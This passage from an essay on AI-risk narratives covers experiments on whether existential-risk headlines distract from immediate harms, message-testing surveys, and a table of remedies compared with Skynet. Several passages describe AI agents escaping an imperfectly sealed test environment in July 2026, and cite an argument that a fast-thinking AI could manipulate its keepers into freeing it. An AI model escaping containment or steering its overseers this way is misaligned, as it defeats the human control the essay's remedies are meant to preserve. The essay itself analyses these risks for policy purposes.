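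The Royal Society thought present harms, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy, were also harder to turn into a good story. One scholar quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that superintelligence was easy to talk about, but that this didn't make it the greatest risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about duller problems such as bias or job losses. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

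Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate risks, and a third about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Across the three experiments, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

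The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

- In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought AI slightly *more* capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points.
- In the second, they thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the many hypotheses in the study, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.
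- In the third and largest experiment, the same measure rose by 0.11 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

In every group, people rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, welcomes the result but criticises Hoes for summarising it online as people prioritising current threats "over sci-fi doom!" According to the post, the phrase suggests that any bias she had ran against the finding. The phrase also shows how readily even a careful researcher refers to science fiction.

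The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers forget about bias. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, because the participants read only five and answered straight away. Ratings also don't force people to choose between dangers. A person can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence has less time for insurance software.

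Critics often mean this second kind of distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI obscure documented harms. The review accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That is good advice, but institutions with fixed budgets may find it hard to follow.

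### Which messages make people want to act?

A warning can be true and distract nobody without leading anyone to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October. They asked which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

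The test used eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of fifteen questions, participants saw four random messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Each participant saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages. Because participants had to choose, they couldn't call everything important, as they can with ordinary ratings.

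Jobs scored highest and children also scored very high, while existential risk had the lowest average. The paper's summary says existential risk came last among all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether they believed them or would sign anything in support. A message that ranked last can still persuade many people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower its average a lot. In the mental health theme, the average fell sharply because of a line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real.

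The researchers' focus groups give some reason for caution about the winning theme too. People cared a great deal about jobs, but they seldom saw the risk to their own work as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond poorly to dangers unconnected to their lives. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that these explanations hold for AI. They think films such as *The Terminator* help audiences imagine a loss of control but make it seem to belong with superheroes and villains. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did move the public, and they attribute this partly to many viewers' memories of the bombed cities of the Second World War.

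If that is right, the attack on Hugging Face could make warnings about control more persuasive, because it gave people a real case to think about. There is little evidence on this so far. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in late July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to messages. The argument that worked with all of them began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to the Hugging Face attack, and then to future catastrophes, including people using AI to control others and AI becoming a threat by itself. It ended with what the government should do.

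Focus groups are too small to show how the whole country would react. But this order fits both earlier studies, since people start with the harms they already care about and can keep caring about them while they hear about the others. It also makes Skynet less necessary, because campaigners who want an example of AI escaping control can now use a real one.

### The remedies that each picture suggests

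People who think of Skynet usually ask for an off switch or a ban on armed robots. The technical arguments support a longer list of remedies: testing AI systems before release, monitoring what they do, limiting what they can access, and setting rules about which decisions people may delegate to them. The table compares these remedies, including whether each would have helped in July 2026.

| Remedy | Does the film suggest it? | Do the technical arguments support it? | Would it have helped against the Hugging Face attack? |
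|---|---|---|---|
| An off switch | Yes, though the attempt to use one starts the war | Yes, if the system has no reason or no means to resist | Only once somebody noticed the attack |
| A ban on armed robots | Yes | Partly: it removes one means of taking control | No, the agents had no weapons |
| Testing before release | No, Skynet's predecessors had a perfect record | Yes | It was a test that went wrong |
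| Monitoring | Hardly | Yes | Yes, if it had raised the alarm earlier |
| Limits on access | Yes, Skynet was "hooked into everything" | Yes | Yes, a properly sealed test would probably have prevented it |
| Rules on delegation | Yes, for nuclear weapons | Yes, for many ordinary decisions too | Not much |

The film and the technical arguments support some of the same precautions, most clearly on nuclear weapons, where both favor having a person decide whether to launch. Both also support not connecting a new system to everything at once.

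The off switch is a more doubtful point of agreement. The film's operators have a way to shut Skynet down, but it fails because they wait until Skynet controls the missiles. A law that requires a switch is useful only if somebody is watching the system and can use the switch in time, which is why the technical list includes monitoring. A switch also does little to prevent the gradual loss of control.

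The technical remedies also have problems. Eden reviewed several in 2016, including sealing an AI system in a closed environment. He cited the writer Vernor Vinge's old objection that a machine thinking millions of times faster than its keepers could give them "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. In July 2026 the agents didn't need that level of intelligence to get out, because OpenAI had left gaps in their closed environment. Eden thought that restricting a machine to yes-or-no answers was more promising. That would limit what the machine could do by itself, but not how much people relied on its answers.

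Eden thought that banning advanced AI, the remedy closest to the raid on Cyberdyne, might drive research underground. He also thought any method of control would need to be enforced worldwide, because companies and armed forces would be tempted to loosen it to get ahead of their rivals.

Many of the technical remedies would also help with present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that anger over chatbots and teenage suicides could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, which would also help against larger dangers. But they warn that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey from June, American voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one. A voter could support such a review out of concern about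 Skynet, biased hiring software or a child's chatbot, and inspectors would do much of the same work in each case.
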